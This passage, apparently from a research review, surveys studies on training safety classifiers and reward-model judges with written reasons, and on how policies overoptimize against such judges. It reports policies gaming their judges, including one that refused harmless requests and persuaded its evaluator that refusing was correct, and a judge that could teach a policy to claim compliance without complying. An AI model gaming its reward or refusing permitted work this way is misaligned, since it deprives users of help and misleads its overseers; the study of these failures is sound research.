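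In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) help explain why good reasons can fail. They distinguish three uses of explanations. A model can learn to write them (targets), read them (inputs), or train under limits derived from them (priors), as with the gradient penalties described earlier. They report that no earlier study using free-text reasons as targets had improved task accuracy, so they focused on inputs and built a system that retrieves explanations of training examples and reads them alongside each new case.

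The experiment used an artificial task. Each input is a list of 20 numbers, and the label depends on whether one particular number occurs more often than another. A code at the start of the list determines which numbers to compare, and the explanation states them. For code 962, the explanation gives the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27), and a second code selects which pair to use. With 500 such codes and 5,000 examples, a model without explanations was right 62 per cent of the time. Retrieved explanations raised its accuracy to over 98 per cent. Ten times as many examples without explanations raised it to only 87 per cent.

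The result was quite different in tests of shortcuts. In one version, the two pairs always agreed in training, so counting either pair gave the right label, as in the toy judge that could score correctness or length. The explanation named only the pair that caused the label. In the test data the pairs agreed half the time, and accuracy was about 75 per cent. A model gets that score by answering yes whenever either pair points to yes. This rule is always right when the pairs agree and right half the time when they disagree. The model still used the shortcut even though the explanation was true, brief and always available.

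Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations can break such ties only if the model can already interpret them. Their model's input was a list of numbers with two more at the end, and nothing in the training labels indicated that those two had a special meaning. Being able to interpret the explanations is one of six conditions they propose. Another is that the explanation must let the model infer something it could not infer as well from the input alone. The other four concern the retrieval system, which must find explanations relevant to new cases and start with reasonably good components.

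On three real datasets, including the one for language inference, retrieved explanations brought no significant improvement. Doubling the number of unexplained examples from 5,000 to 10,000 did bring a significant improvement on the one dataset where they report that comparison. They expected pretraining to make language models better at interpreting explanations. Current models understand a sentence such as "length should not count", so they meet the condition for using explanations they read. But training a model to write that sentence may not change how it reaches its verdicts.

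### Safety classifiers that write reasons

Safety classifiers for chatbots, also called guard models, screen users' prompts and the chatbot's responses. *RSafe* (2025), which proposes a safeguard that reasons, notes that Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma learned from labelled examples under explicit safety policies. Several teams have since trained classifiers on reasons. In the three projects below, a large language model received each example with its correct label and wrote a justification, so the reasons explain verdicts already known.

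In *ThinkGuard*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the label-first order. They trained Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, on about 15,000 examples, with and without critiques. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items the classifier catches with the share of the items it flags that are harmful.

| Test set | Labels only | Label then critique |
|---|---|---|
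| BeaverTails (same source as the training data) | 83.7 | 82.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| ToxicChat (includes adversarial prompts) | 56.0 | 63.5 |
| WildGuardMix (includes adversarial prompts) | 73.8 | 78.7 |

Critiques helped only on the two sets with adversarial prompts, as one would expect if they had weakened the classifier's shortcuts. But the sets differ in many other ways, and the table reports a single result for each classifier. The classifier writes the critique after the label, so the improvement must come from training. When Wen and colleagues put the critique first, accuracy on BeaverTails was 78.1 per cent, compared with 81.2 per cent with the label first and 79.1 per cent with training on labels alone.

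In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to give a reason before the verdict. The first stage of training used about 127,000 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps. The second stage trained the models to prefer reasoning that ended in the right verdict on difficult examples. The 8-billion-parameter model's average F1 score over three tasks was 67.5 when trained on labels only, 83.3 after the first stage and 84.0 after the second.

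This 16-point gain overstates the value of the reasons, because the comparison model was oddly weak. A label-only model trained on one of the four data sources scored 78.9, so adding the other three made the label-only model much worse. Most of the drop was in recognizing whether a chatbot had refused a request. In judging whether a response was harmful, the task closest to a reward model's, the 8-billion-parameter classifier scored 79.8 with labels only and 80.0 with reasons.

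Liu and colleagues also describe their classifier as more robust to adversarial attacks, citing a 5.4-point lead on ToxicChat. That lead is over GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that was only prompted to reason, not over a classifier trained on the same labels. On the prompts in WildGuard's test set, which also include attacks, their classifier scored 89.2, while WildGuard, which was trained on labels, scored 88.9. Such differences are hard to interpret because the benchmarks contain errors. When three annotators rechecked the classifier's apparent mistakes, its score for detecting harmful prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9. However, the annotators could see the classifier's explanations, some of which may have persuaded them that a wrong answer was right.

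*Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) has the cleanest comparison. It compares versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same data, with labels only or with reasons before the label. One version trained on half the examples in each form, so that users could switch the reasons on or off. The paper tests the classifiers on standard safety benchmarks and two sets of custom rules. One set adds new prohibitions, such as a ban on tax advice. The other covers settings where the usual assumptions fail, such as games in which slurs are acceptable or legal work that requires graphic descriptions. The table gives F1 scores.

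| Classifier | Safety benchmarks | New prohibitions | Settings where usual assumptions fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without safety training | 77.4 | 74.6 | 82.2 |
| Labels only | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| Reason then label | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| One-sentence reason then label | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| Both forms, reasons on | 84.6 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| Both forms, reasons off | 84.7 | 87.7 | 83.2 |

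On the safety benchmarks, reasons added about one point, and the mixed classifier, trained on both forms, did just as well with its reasons switched off, so here too the reasons acted mainly as a training signal. In the training data, a slur usually indicates harmful content, but under the rules in the last column it may not, so a classifier that relies on the association will fail. On that test, label-only training did not improve on the original model. Full reasons added more than six points, but one-sentence reasons added only two, and switching the reasons off lowered the mixed classifier's score by more than three.

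This is the best evidence in these studies that writing a reason first can stop a verdict from depending on a learned association. A second training set gave a similar pattern, with scores of 80.0 for an existing label-trained classifier, 84.8 with full reasons and 81.0 with one-sentence reasons. But the classifier in this test was given the new rules and could apply them in its reasoning, whereas a judge facing an unknown exploit has no such rule to apply. Sreedhar and colleagues also averaged their scores over repeated outputs, not repeated training runs, so chance differences between trained models could account for part of the gain.

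### The 2022 findings in larger models

The newer classifiers have up to ten times as many parameters as the largest model that Ross, Peters and Marasović trained in their 2022 study, though they are still small compared with leading models. The harm that study found with larger training sets has not reappeared in them. Training on reasons improved results under unfamiliar rules even with all of the roughly 87,000 examples in the WildGuard data. In the ThinkGuard experiments, the advantage of critiques grew as the training set increased from 3,000 to 15,000 examples, on one measure of accuracy that gives rare kinds of harm equal weight. But these studies did not test on subsets where known shortcuts fail, which is where the 2022 harm mainly appeared. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) tested models that write reasons, using 19 datasets outside their training data, and cites the 2022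 study as evidence of a benefit with small training sets.

Training with reasons may let a classifier learn from fewer examples, but the evidence is uncertain. In experiments by Sreedhar and colleagues, a model trained on 500 examples with reasons had an F1 score of 82.8 on the safety benchmarks, almost as high as the 83.2 from training on the whole dataset with labels only. The main comparison doesn't include a label-only model trained on 500 examples, so it doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

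The first stage of GuardReasoner's training raised average F1 by 6, 9 and 16 points as model size increased, but the weak label-only model inflates the 16-point gain. Against the models trained on a single data source, the gains were 7, 8 and 4 points, so larger models no longer clearly benefit more.

Larger models may do better when they write the reason first. In the ThinkGuard study, GPT-4o without extra training averaged 64.4 on the four test sets when it answered directly and 71.2 when it reasoned first. However, Liu and colleagues found almost no difference for GPT-4. The ThinkGuard result at 8 billion parameters still favoured writing the label first, so model size alone does not determine which order works better.

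Longer reasons helped under the unusual rules, which partly supports the finding that content matters. The published comparisons for these three classifiers test reasons against bare labels but not against mismatched reasons, the control that made the 2022 result informative. They also don't show whether arguments against the wrong verdict still do harm.

These benchmarks use a fixed set of adversarial prompts, usually meant to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. Nobody chose the prompts by searching for errors in the classifier being tested, so good results on them are only indirect evidence that the classifier would resist such a search.

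## Do reward models that reason before judging hold up better under optimization?

Developers train policies against reward models, so experiments with these judges can directly test how well they resist optimization. Reward models that write reasons usually beat scalar ones on fixed test sets and in best-of-N selection. The evidence conflicts for longer optimization. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that policies trained against judges that gave no reasons were usually rated higher. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the opposite. Raychev and colleagues rewarded their reasoning judges only for correct verdicts, whereas Liu and colleagues first trained theirs to copy the reasoning of the model that supplied the labels.

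### From supplied critiques to rewards for verdicts

The simplest judge that gives reasons is an ordinary language model with grading instructions in its prompt. In 2024, these judges generally picked the preferred response less reliably than scalar reward models, which were trained for the task.

One way to combine the two was to give a scalar model critiques written by another language model. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) reports that critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter judge on all five test sets, while critiques from a 7-billion-parameter chat model lowered it on three. The benefit therefore depended on the quality of the critiques. This kind of judge also needs the other model to write a critique of every response it scores.

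Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained judges to write their own critiques, in three steps:

1. The judge learns to imitate critiques written by Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model.
2. The judge writes new critiques of the same responses, and these replace the originals in the training data.
3. The judge learns to score each response after reading its own critique, using the Bradley–Terry loss plus a term that preserves its ability to write critiques.

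On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, these judges were 4.7 points more accurate than scalar ones at 8 billion parameters and 5.8 points more accurate at 70 billion. The gains were smaller when the judges chose the best of 16 responses. Their choices beat a fixed opponent more often than the scalar judges' choices did, by 1.8 percentage points at the smaller size and 0.9 at the larger. Llama 3.1 405B both labelled the training pairs and judged these comparisons, so these gains in win rate show that the judges fit that model's preferences better, not necessarily that they chose better responses.

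When Ankner and his co-authors skipped the second step and trained the scoring component on the larger model's critiques, the best-of-16 win rate fell by 3.3 and 1.6 points, to below that of the scalar judges. The scoring component had learned to rely on better critiques than the judge could write.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, removed the separate scoring component. Their judge checks a mathematical solution step by step in writing and then answers whether it is correct. The score is the probability of the word "Yes", averaged over K written checks:

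score = (1/K) · [p(Yes | check 1) + … + p(Yes | check K)]

They normally used K = 32. Gemini 1.0 Pro was given a correct solution when it wrote the training checks for school mathematics, and the team kept only the checks that ended in the right verdict. The correct solution was privileged information in Vapnik's sense, because the judge never saw it. Training on checks that Gemini wrote without the solution produced a markedly worse judge.

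The paper's headline figures compare the new judge with using no judge. The table gives a fairer comparison, with a scalar judge. Both judges were trained only on school mathematics, and the table shows the percentage of problems solved with best-of-N selection.

| Subject | No judge | Scalar judge | Judge with written checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
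| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The advantage was larger on problems less like the training data. On competition problems, the judge with written checks needed five candidate solutions to match the scalar judge with 32. The written checks don't account for all of this advantage, because that judge had also been trained to write correct solutions and the scalar judge had not. But a version with this extra training and no written checks did only about as well as the scalar judge or slightly better.

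Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, trained a judge without supplying it with reasons. The judge improved through repeated rounds of training on its own reasoning, and it generalized to new kinds of data better than ordinary classifiers did. In 2025 many researchers turned to reinforcement learning that rewarded the judge for a correct verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes this shift to the success of reasoning models.

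The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The judge writes several assessments of the same pair of responses. Each earns a reward r of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. Training then makes each assessment more or less probable in proportion to

(r − group average) / (group standard deviation)

If six of eight assessments reach the right verdict, each of the six gets +0.58 and each of the other two gets −1.73. A correct assessment gets +0.58 whether its reasoning is good or bad.

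J1, a 2025 judge, was trained with GRPO and an extra reward for giving the same verdict when the order of the two responses is swapped. Some judges that year still learned from supplied reasons. Liu and colleagues list RM-R1 among those that copied another model's reasoning.

These early results support reasoning judges, but picking the best of 16 or 32 ordinary attempts is a mild test.

### The 2026 scaling study

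Raychev and his co-authors tested judges during policy training. They chose creative writing because no program can check whether a story is good. They used pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, with the higher-voted story labelled as better.

The gold evaluator was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 21,000 of these pairs. It agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs and, to save computation, gave verdicts without reasons. It relabelled about 22,000 other pairs, which became the training data for judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

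At each size, answer-only judges learned to output the gold verdict directly through supervised training, while reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained with GRPO. The reasoning judges were meant to earn a bonus for being right in both orders of a pair. But the bonus doubled every correct reward in a group, so dividing by the standard deviation cancelled it, and the reward in effect depended only on the verdict.

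Each judge then trained policies through online direct preference optimization (DPO). At every step, the policy writes two new stories for each of 192 prompts and the judge picks the better one, reading the pair in both orders. Training minimizes

log(1 + exp[β·m(rejected) − β·m(chosen)])

where m is the logarithm of a story's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under a fixed reference policy. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with βm in place of the judge's score. The constant β, normally 0.02 here, controls how strongly training holds the policy to the reference. Every ten steps, the gold evaluator compared stories from different stages and runs, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons.

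On fixed data, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. The 4-billion-parameter model agreed with the gold labels 60.0 per cent of the time before training and 83.2 per cent after GRPO. But after policy training, the gold evaluator usually rated the best policy from the answer-only judge above the best policy from the reasoning judge. The table shows the answer-only policy's lead in Elo points, with sizes in billions of parameters.

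| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead at peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges came out ahead in seven of the eight settings. Their average lead over all eight was 126 points, which corresponds to winning 67 per cent of comparisons. Averaging the five best stages of each run gives the same seven wins and a mean lead of 107 points.

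Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, averaging 130 points by the end of the run compared with 60 for the others. In one clear case of overoptimization, a 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are separate, so only the directions can be compared. Larger policies began to overoptimize sooner. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end.

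Training a judge for longer could also make the resulting policy worse. Raychev and his co-authors saved one reasoning judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 trained a better policy than the version from step 300, even though it was less accurate (79.2 per cent against 82.3 per cent).

They hypothesize that a judge rewarded only for verdicts may learn reasoning that supports the right labels on human-written stories but fails on the policy's stories. They did not measure this. They also show why two equally accurate judges may not be equally useful for training. Reversing one label changes the gradient of the loss by β times the gradient of m(chosen) − m(rejected). The damage therefore depends on which pairs the judge gets wrong, while accuracy measures only how many.

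### How far the result goes

The study's answer-only judges were trained with supervised learning and its reasoning judges with reinforcement learning, so either the reasoning or the training method could explain the reversal. An answer-only judge trained with GRPO would have helped to separate the two effects.

The gold evaluator may also have favoured the judges that came out ahead. Like them, it was an answer-only Qwen3 model, and they had learned from its labels. If such models share preferences that emerge on unusual text, an answer-only judge would lead its policy towards stories that the gold evaluator also overrates. Raychev and his co-authors acknowledge this possibility and propose checking whether the gold evaluator's verdicts on late policy outputs drift towards those of the untrained model it came from.

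A small check with another judge gives some reason for concern about the original result. A larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compared 40 pairs of stories from the best-rated policies in each of two settings. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 17 of 40 cases with the 4-billion-parameter judges and in 25 of 40 with the 14-billion ones. The total of 42 out of 80 is compatible with a modest advantage for either side (the 95 per cent interval is 42 to 63 per cent), but it is fewer than the roughly 60 wins predicted by the original Elo leads of 135 and 269 points. The larger model was also an answer-only judge and had different grading instructions, so this check can't settle which policy wrote better stories.

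With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94 per cent of the stories the answer-only policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. A high gold rating evidently did not rule out very repetitive writing.

The intervals also understate the role of chance, because they reflect only the resampling of recorded comparisons, and each setting had a single training run. Ratings could change a lot within ten steps, so a loss measured from peak to final step is approximate. In one comparison, the rating of a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge rose from 414 to 542 between steps 450 and 460.

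The runs were also short, so the answer-only judges may not have been under enough optimization pressure to fail. Three of the four answer-only policies with the highest ratings peaked at step 430 or later, and lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 in a separate answer-only experiment kept improving the gold rating. A policy wrote about 180,000 stories in 460 steps, while the policies in the study by Liu and colleagues, where judges without reasons failed badly, wrote at least 1.2 million responses.

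### Echo-N1 and its scalar baseline

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite pattern for an emotional-support chatbot. It compares a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge with WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter scalar reward model. The scalar model did worse despite being larger and having trained on the same preference pairs.

The scalar judge was more accurate than the reasoning judge on held-out pairs (98.0 per cent compared with 93.3) and on responses from an unfamiliar model (78.3 compared with 69.0). The reasoning judge faced a stricter test, however, because it had to be right in both orders of a pair. In reinforcement learning, the scalar judge failed almost at once. The policy's responses grew to the maximum length within a few steps, because the preferred answers in the training pairs were usually longer and the scalar judge had learned to favour length. With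 the reasoning judge, the reward rose steadily.

The reasoning judge learned from much more than the pairs, though. It was first trained on reasoning that the team had filtered for sound logic and partly reviewed by hand, and its later training also rewarded the quality of its reasoning steps. It also gave rewards differently. It compared each response with a fixed reference answer and rewarded it only if it was better, whereas the scalar judge normally scored responses directly.

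Echo-N1 tested the effect of this difference in how the judges were used. When the scalar judge also had to compare responses with a reference answer, it began to fail after about 4,000 samples instead of 3,000. Replacing its continuous score with a better-or-worse reward also delayed the failure. Neither change prevented the failure, so the two probably account for only part of the reasoning judge's advantage. The rest could come from writing reasons, the curated reasoning, or the rewards for good steps.

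The comparison also lacked a separate gold evaluator, and the team relied on response length, the reward curve and the variety of the policy's outputs. A smooth rise in reward is weak evidence of quality, because the judge's rating also rose in the creative-writing run whose gold rating collapsed. The finished chatbot did improve in other tests, succeeding in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, while the model it started from succeeded in none. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored those conversations, had also written the reference answers and helped create the preference data.

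A second judge from the same project shows that written reasons alone are not enough. It also reasoned before deciding whether a message came from a person or a machine. One version was given only the message. It was 90.8 per cent accurate on the test set and 90.6 per cent accurate on a collection of outputs that had fooled earlier judges, but a policy trained against it still learned to write natural-sounding messages that did not follow from the conversation. A version that was also given the conversation worked better in training, although it recognized only 31.3 per cent of the outputs in the collection. Access to the conversation mattered more here than accuracy on past exploits.

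### A gold judge that writes reasons

Liu and colleagues ran the closest counterpart to the creative-writing study. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that produces readable reasoning before it answers. It scored responses to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores, then used them as judges for three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters in runs of up to 1,200 steps.

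The judges without reasons behaved like the scalar models that Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied. Most policies trained against them reached the judge's maximum score of 9, while the gold score rose at first and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the collapse, and neither did a KL penalty.

The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold evaluator's reasoning and scores, and then trained with GRPO to predict the scores. Policies trained against the judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving in gold score, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. With the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, the policy's gold score still declined eventually, but it peaked higher and declined more mildly than with the counterpart judge trained without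 reasons.

The sudden improvement was misleading. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from one of the most successful policies and found that it consistently refused harmless requests and persuaded the gold evaluator that refusing was correct. This made the policy useless by any ordinary standard. Its judge had held up only in the sense that it still agreed with the gold evaluator, which the policy was fooling in the same way.

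The gold evaluator's scores stopped tracking quality under pressure from a policy that had never trained against it directly, so the rise in those scores under reasoning judges is not evidence of better responses. The collapse under judges without reasons is still informative, because it shows that two evaluators came to disagree sharply.

### More computation or more information?

A judge rewarded only for its verdicts learns one fact from each pair, whether or not it writes reasons. Writing reasons gives it more computation to reach the verdict, but no new information about why the label is right. A judge that learns from the reasons behind the labels does get that information, which the theory of explanations requires. Liu and colleagues tested the two treatments separately. The table shows agreement with the gold evaluator's scores on fixed data, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

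| Judge | Size (billions) | Agreement | Gold score of its policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 14 | 87.8 | Collapses |
| No reasons, but reads criteria written by the gold evaluator | 14 | 89.7 | Collapses |
| Writes reasons, rewarded only for its scores | 4 | 85.1 | Collapses |
| Writes reasons, rewarded only for its scores | 8 | 86.0 | Collapses |
| Copied short reasoning (about 40 tokens) | 8 | 79.9 | Declines |
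| Copied medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 8 | 86.0 | Better, but below full reasoning on average |
| Copied full reasoning | 4 | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| Copied full reasoning (about 980 tokens) | 8 | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

Agreement on fixed data does not explain these outcomes. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differ by less than one point in agreement, yet one kept its policies' gold scores rising and the other did not. The judge given written criteria had the highest agreement in the table and still failed. For the judges trained to copy reasoning, GRPO mainly reduced malformed outputs, from 5–10 per cent to under 1 per cent, so most of their difference from the other judges must have come from the copying.

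Both 2026 studies found that writing reasons did not protect a judge when training rewarded only the verdict. In general requests, such judges failed much as judges without reasons did, and in creative writing they usually did worse. The apparent conflict between the studies concerns judges that had learned from the gold evaluator's own reasoning. The creative-writing study had no such judges because its gold evaluator wrote no reasons to copy. Raychev and his co-authors instead trained a judge on reasoning from a Qwen3 model of the same size as the gold evaluator, but it reached only 64.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.2 for GRPO. Reasoning from a model that did not produce the labels seems to be a poor substitute for the reasons behind them.

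The evidence that the content of the copied reasons matters is still incomplete. Training a judge to copy about 980 tokens per example is very different from training it with a single reward, whatever the content of those tokens. Liu and colleagues did not run the mismatched-reasons control used in the 2022 study of self-rationalizing classifiers. They also did not test reasoning from a different model that had reached the same scores, which would show whether a judge needs good reasons or only this evaluator's reasons.

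That distinction matters because in both studies the best-performing judges were those most like the gold evaluator. An answer-only evaluator gave higher scores to policies optimised against answer-only judges, and a reasoning evaluator gave higher scores to policies optimised against judges trained to imitate its reasoning. Such training can bring a judge closer to the evaluator even on outputs selected by a search, which training on labels alone did not do. But the judge also learns the evaluator's mistakes, and a policy that exploits one will get high scores from both.

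## Does grading the reasons as well as the verdict help?

A judge that compares two responses can be right half the time by guessing. Suppose it finds the decisive difference in half of all pairs and guesses on the rest. It is then right 75 per cent of the time, and a third of its right verdicts are guesses. If a mathematics problem has a thousand possible answers, a solver that is right 75 per cent of the time must have worked out nearly all of its right answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* concludes from this contrast that rewarding right answers trains solvers well but judges poorly.

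The paper tested the argument on HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons in which human annotators explained their preferences. Among cases where the judge gave the right verdict, its critique failed to match the annotators' main points 26 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. By contrast, when models solved mathematics problems, right answers with faulty working were very rare. In one comparison of two answers about the French Revolution, a judge called both factually correct and chose the better organized one. The annotator preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors. A judge that overlooks such errors could easily choose a well-organized answer that is wrong.

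### What outcome-only training leaves open

A generative judge writes its critique before its verdict, so the probability of its output is the probability of the critique times the probability of the verdict given that critique.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* classifies training methods by the factors they supervise.

| Judge | Critique | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | None | Supervised |
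| Scalar reward model with stated criteria | Developers supply the criteria and their weights | Supervised |
| Generative, outcome-only training | Not supervised | Supervised |
| Generative, with graded reasons | Supervised | Supervised |

Stated criteria work when developers can list them in advance. For a database query, the criteria might be valid syntax and speed. In role-play or open conversation, the criteria that matter change from case to case.

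The entry "not supervised" needs a qualification, because reinforcement learning also changes the probability of the critique that preceded a rewarded verdict. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) state in *Judging the Justification* that when training rewards only the verdict, the expected reward is the probability of the right verdict, summed over every critique that could lead to it. Two judges with the same total therefore get the same expected reward, however different their critiques.

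### Two ways to measure the reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure how many of the annotators' reasons a judge finds. GPT-5 first splits the annotators' comments on each HelpSteer3 pair into separate, specific points and drops vague ones. The judge then lists its own reasons, and another language model scores how well each of them matches each human point, from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human point, so one broad remark cannot earn credit for several. With S for the total score of the best such matching, rationale consistency is

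average over all pairs of S / (number of human points)

One pair in the study is two sets of advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotators preferred set B and made four points: set A never names the product, uses hashtags, and exceeds the limit, while set B leaves out the required idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 made three of the four points, for a score of 75 per cent, and o3-mini made none. o3-mini praised set B for its heading saying that the advertisements are under 100 characters, but did not count the characters. A policy trained against such a judge could learn to claim that it has followed an instruction instead of following it.

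Across 1,000 pairs, o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50 per cent lower. The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4 on that measure. Wang and his co-authors call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that hides its goals from its developers, and nothing in their experiments suggests that these models intended to do so.

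Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, use a pass-or-fail grade instead. A meta-judge, a model that grades a judge's reasons, reads a reference explanation and picks out the points that decided the comparison. It then checks whether the judge named them. Spurious correctness is the share of right verdicts that fail this check:

spurious correctness = (right verdicts with failed reasons) / (all right verdicts)

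The fidelity score is the share of all cases in which both the verdict and the reason are right, so it equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). In one example, a user has frozen during a presentation. The judge correctly picks the kinder response, but only because that response has bullet points.

Both measures depend on where the reference explanation comes from and which model does the matching. On HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues found a spurious correctness of 12 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, less than half the 26 per cent that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports for the same model and data source. Gemini 3 Pro, which also wrote the reference explanations and served as meta-judge, had the lowest rate in the R-Align study, 6 per cent. The measures are more reliable for comparing judges within one study than as absolute error rates. In Wang and colleagues' experiments,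 for instance, replacing the matching model barely changed the models' scores.

A failed check does not prove that the reason was bad, because a pair can have several good reasons for the same preference.

### Outcome-only training can make the reasons worse

Wang and his co-authors trained Qwen3 judges by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on either the verdict alone or both the verdict and the reasons. The table shows how the judges' reasons changed. DeepSeek-R1, a separate reasoning model, did the matching and sorted the individual reasons into types.

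| Measure | Before training | Outcome-only | Reasons graded too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that cite specific evidence | 94% | 45% | 99% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |
| Reasons about style alone | 4% | 26% | 3% |
| Reasons that nobody could check | 2% | 21% | under 1% |

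The two kinds of training improved verdict accuracy on the training data almost equally, so the difference did not show up in accuracy. Wang and his co-authors think the outcome-only judge stopped checking details because careful checking added little to its reward. The near-perfect figures in the last column are less surprising than they look, because the matching instructions used for the reward scored vague reasons as zero.

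Lai and colleagues found a similar decline in a larger judge but not consistently in a smaller one. The table shows spurious correctness as a percentage on three sets of comparisons.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, before training | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| 14 billion, outcome-only | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 |
| 14 billion, reasons graded too | 29.2 | 14.6 | 26.9 |
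| 8 billion, before training | 45.8 | 24.6 | 45.2 |
| 8 billion, outcome-only | 44.6 | 25.9 | 47.4 |
| 8 billion, reasons graded too | 34.6 | 21.7 | 34.9 |

Outcome-only training raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but its fidelity score fell from 44.5 to 40.1 because the right verdicts that lost their good reasons outnumbered the additional right verdicts. At 8 billion parameters, outcome-only training changed spurious correctness by only one or two points, and in one case lowered it.

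These results describe what the judges wrote, which is only indirect evidence of what their verdicts depended on. A judge can detect an error in one response but write that the other is "more detailed."

### Three rewards for better reasons

**A bonus for similarity.** *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* adds a bonus of λ, between 0 and 1, to the reward for a right verdict:

1. An output in the wrong format gets −1, and a wrong verdict gets 0.
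2. If the verdict is right, GPT-5-mini extracts the main arguments from the judge's critique and the human one and counts the matches.
3. From these counts it computes an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's arguments that match with the share of the human arguments found.
4. The reward is 1 + λ if F1 is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the annotator gave two main arguments and the judge gives three. If one of the judge's arguments matches the annotator's, F1 is 0.4 and the judge gets no bonus, but if two match, F1 is 0.8 and it gets the bonus.

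This grading is much more accurate when the model can compare the critique with a human one. On 49 critiques that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-5-mini agreed with 42 of the labels when it had a human critique for comparison. When it judged the critique's accuracy without one, it agreed with 24, about as many as a coin toss would. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 45 labels with the human critique and 36 without it.

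Only 36,000 of the 164,000 training comparisons had human critiques. For the rest, the researchers used a scalar meta-judge to predict the bonus, and they kept updating the meta-judge as the judge's writing changed. In a smaller experiment, they left out the meta-judge and gave the bonus only where human critiques existed. The resulting judge was less accurate than one trained on verdicts alone.

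**Matched reasons multiplied by the verdict.** Wang and his co-authors compute the reward in four steps:

1. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance and gives a verdict.
2. A language model matches the list one-to-one with the human points.
3. At each position k that holds a matched reason, training computes the share of the first k reasons that match. It adds up these shares and divides the sum by the number of human points.
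4. It multiplies the result by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong.

If there are four human points and the judge's list matches three of them, at positions 1, 2 and 4, the reward is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/4, or 0.69. The same three matches at positions 3, 4 and 5 earn only 0.36, so the judge scores higher when it puts the important reasons first. Adding the two parts instead of multiplying them gave slightly higher benchmark scores, but the judge's reasons contradicted its verdict much more often.

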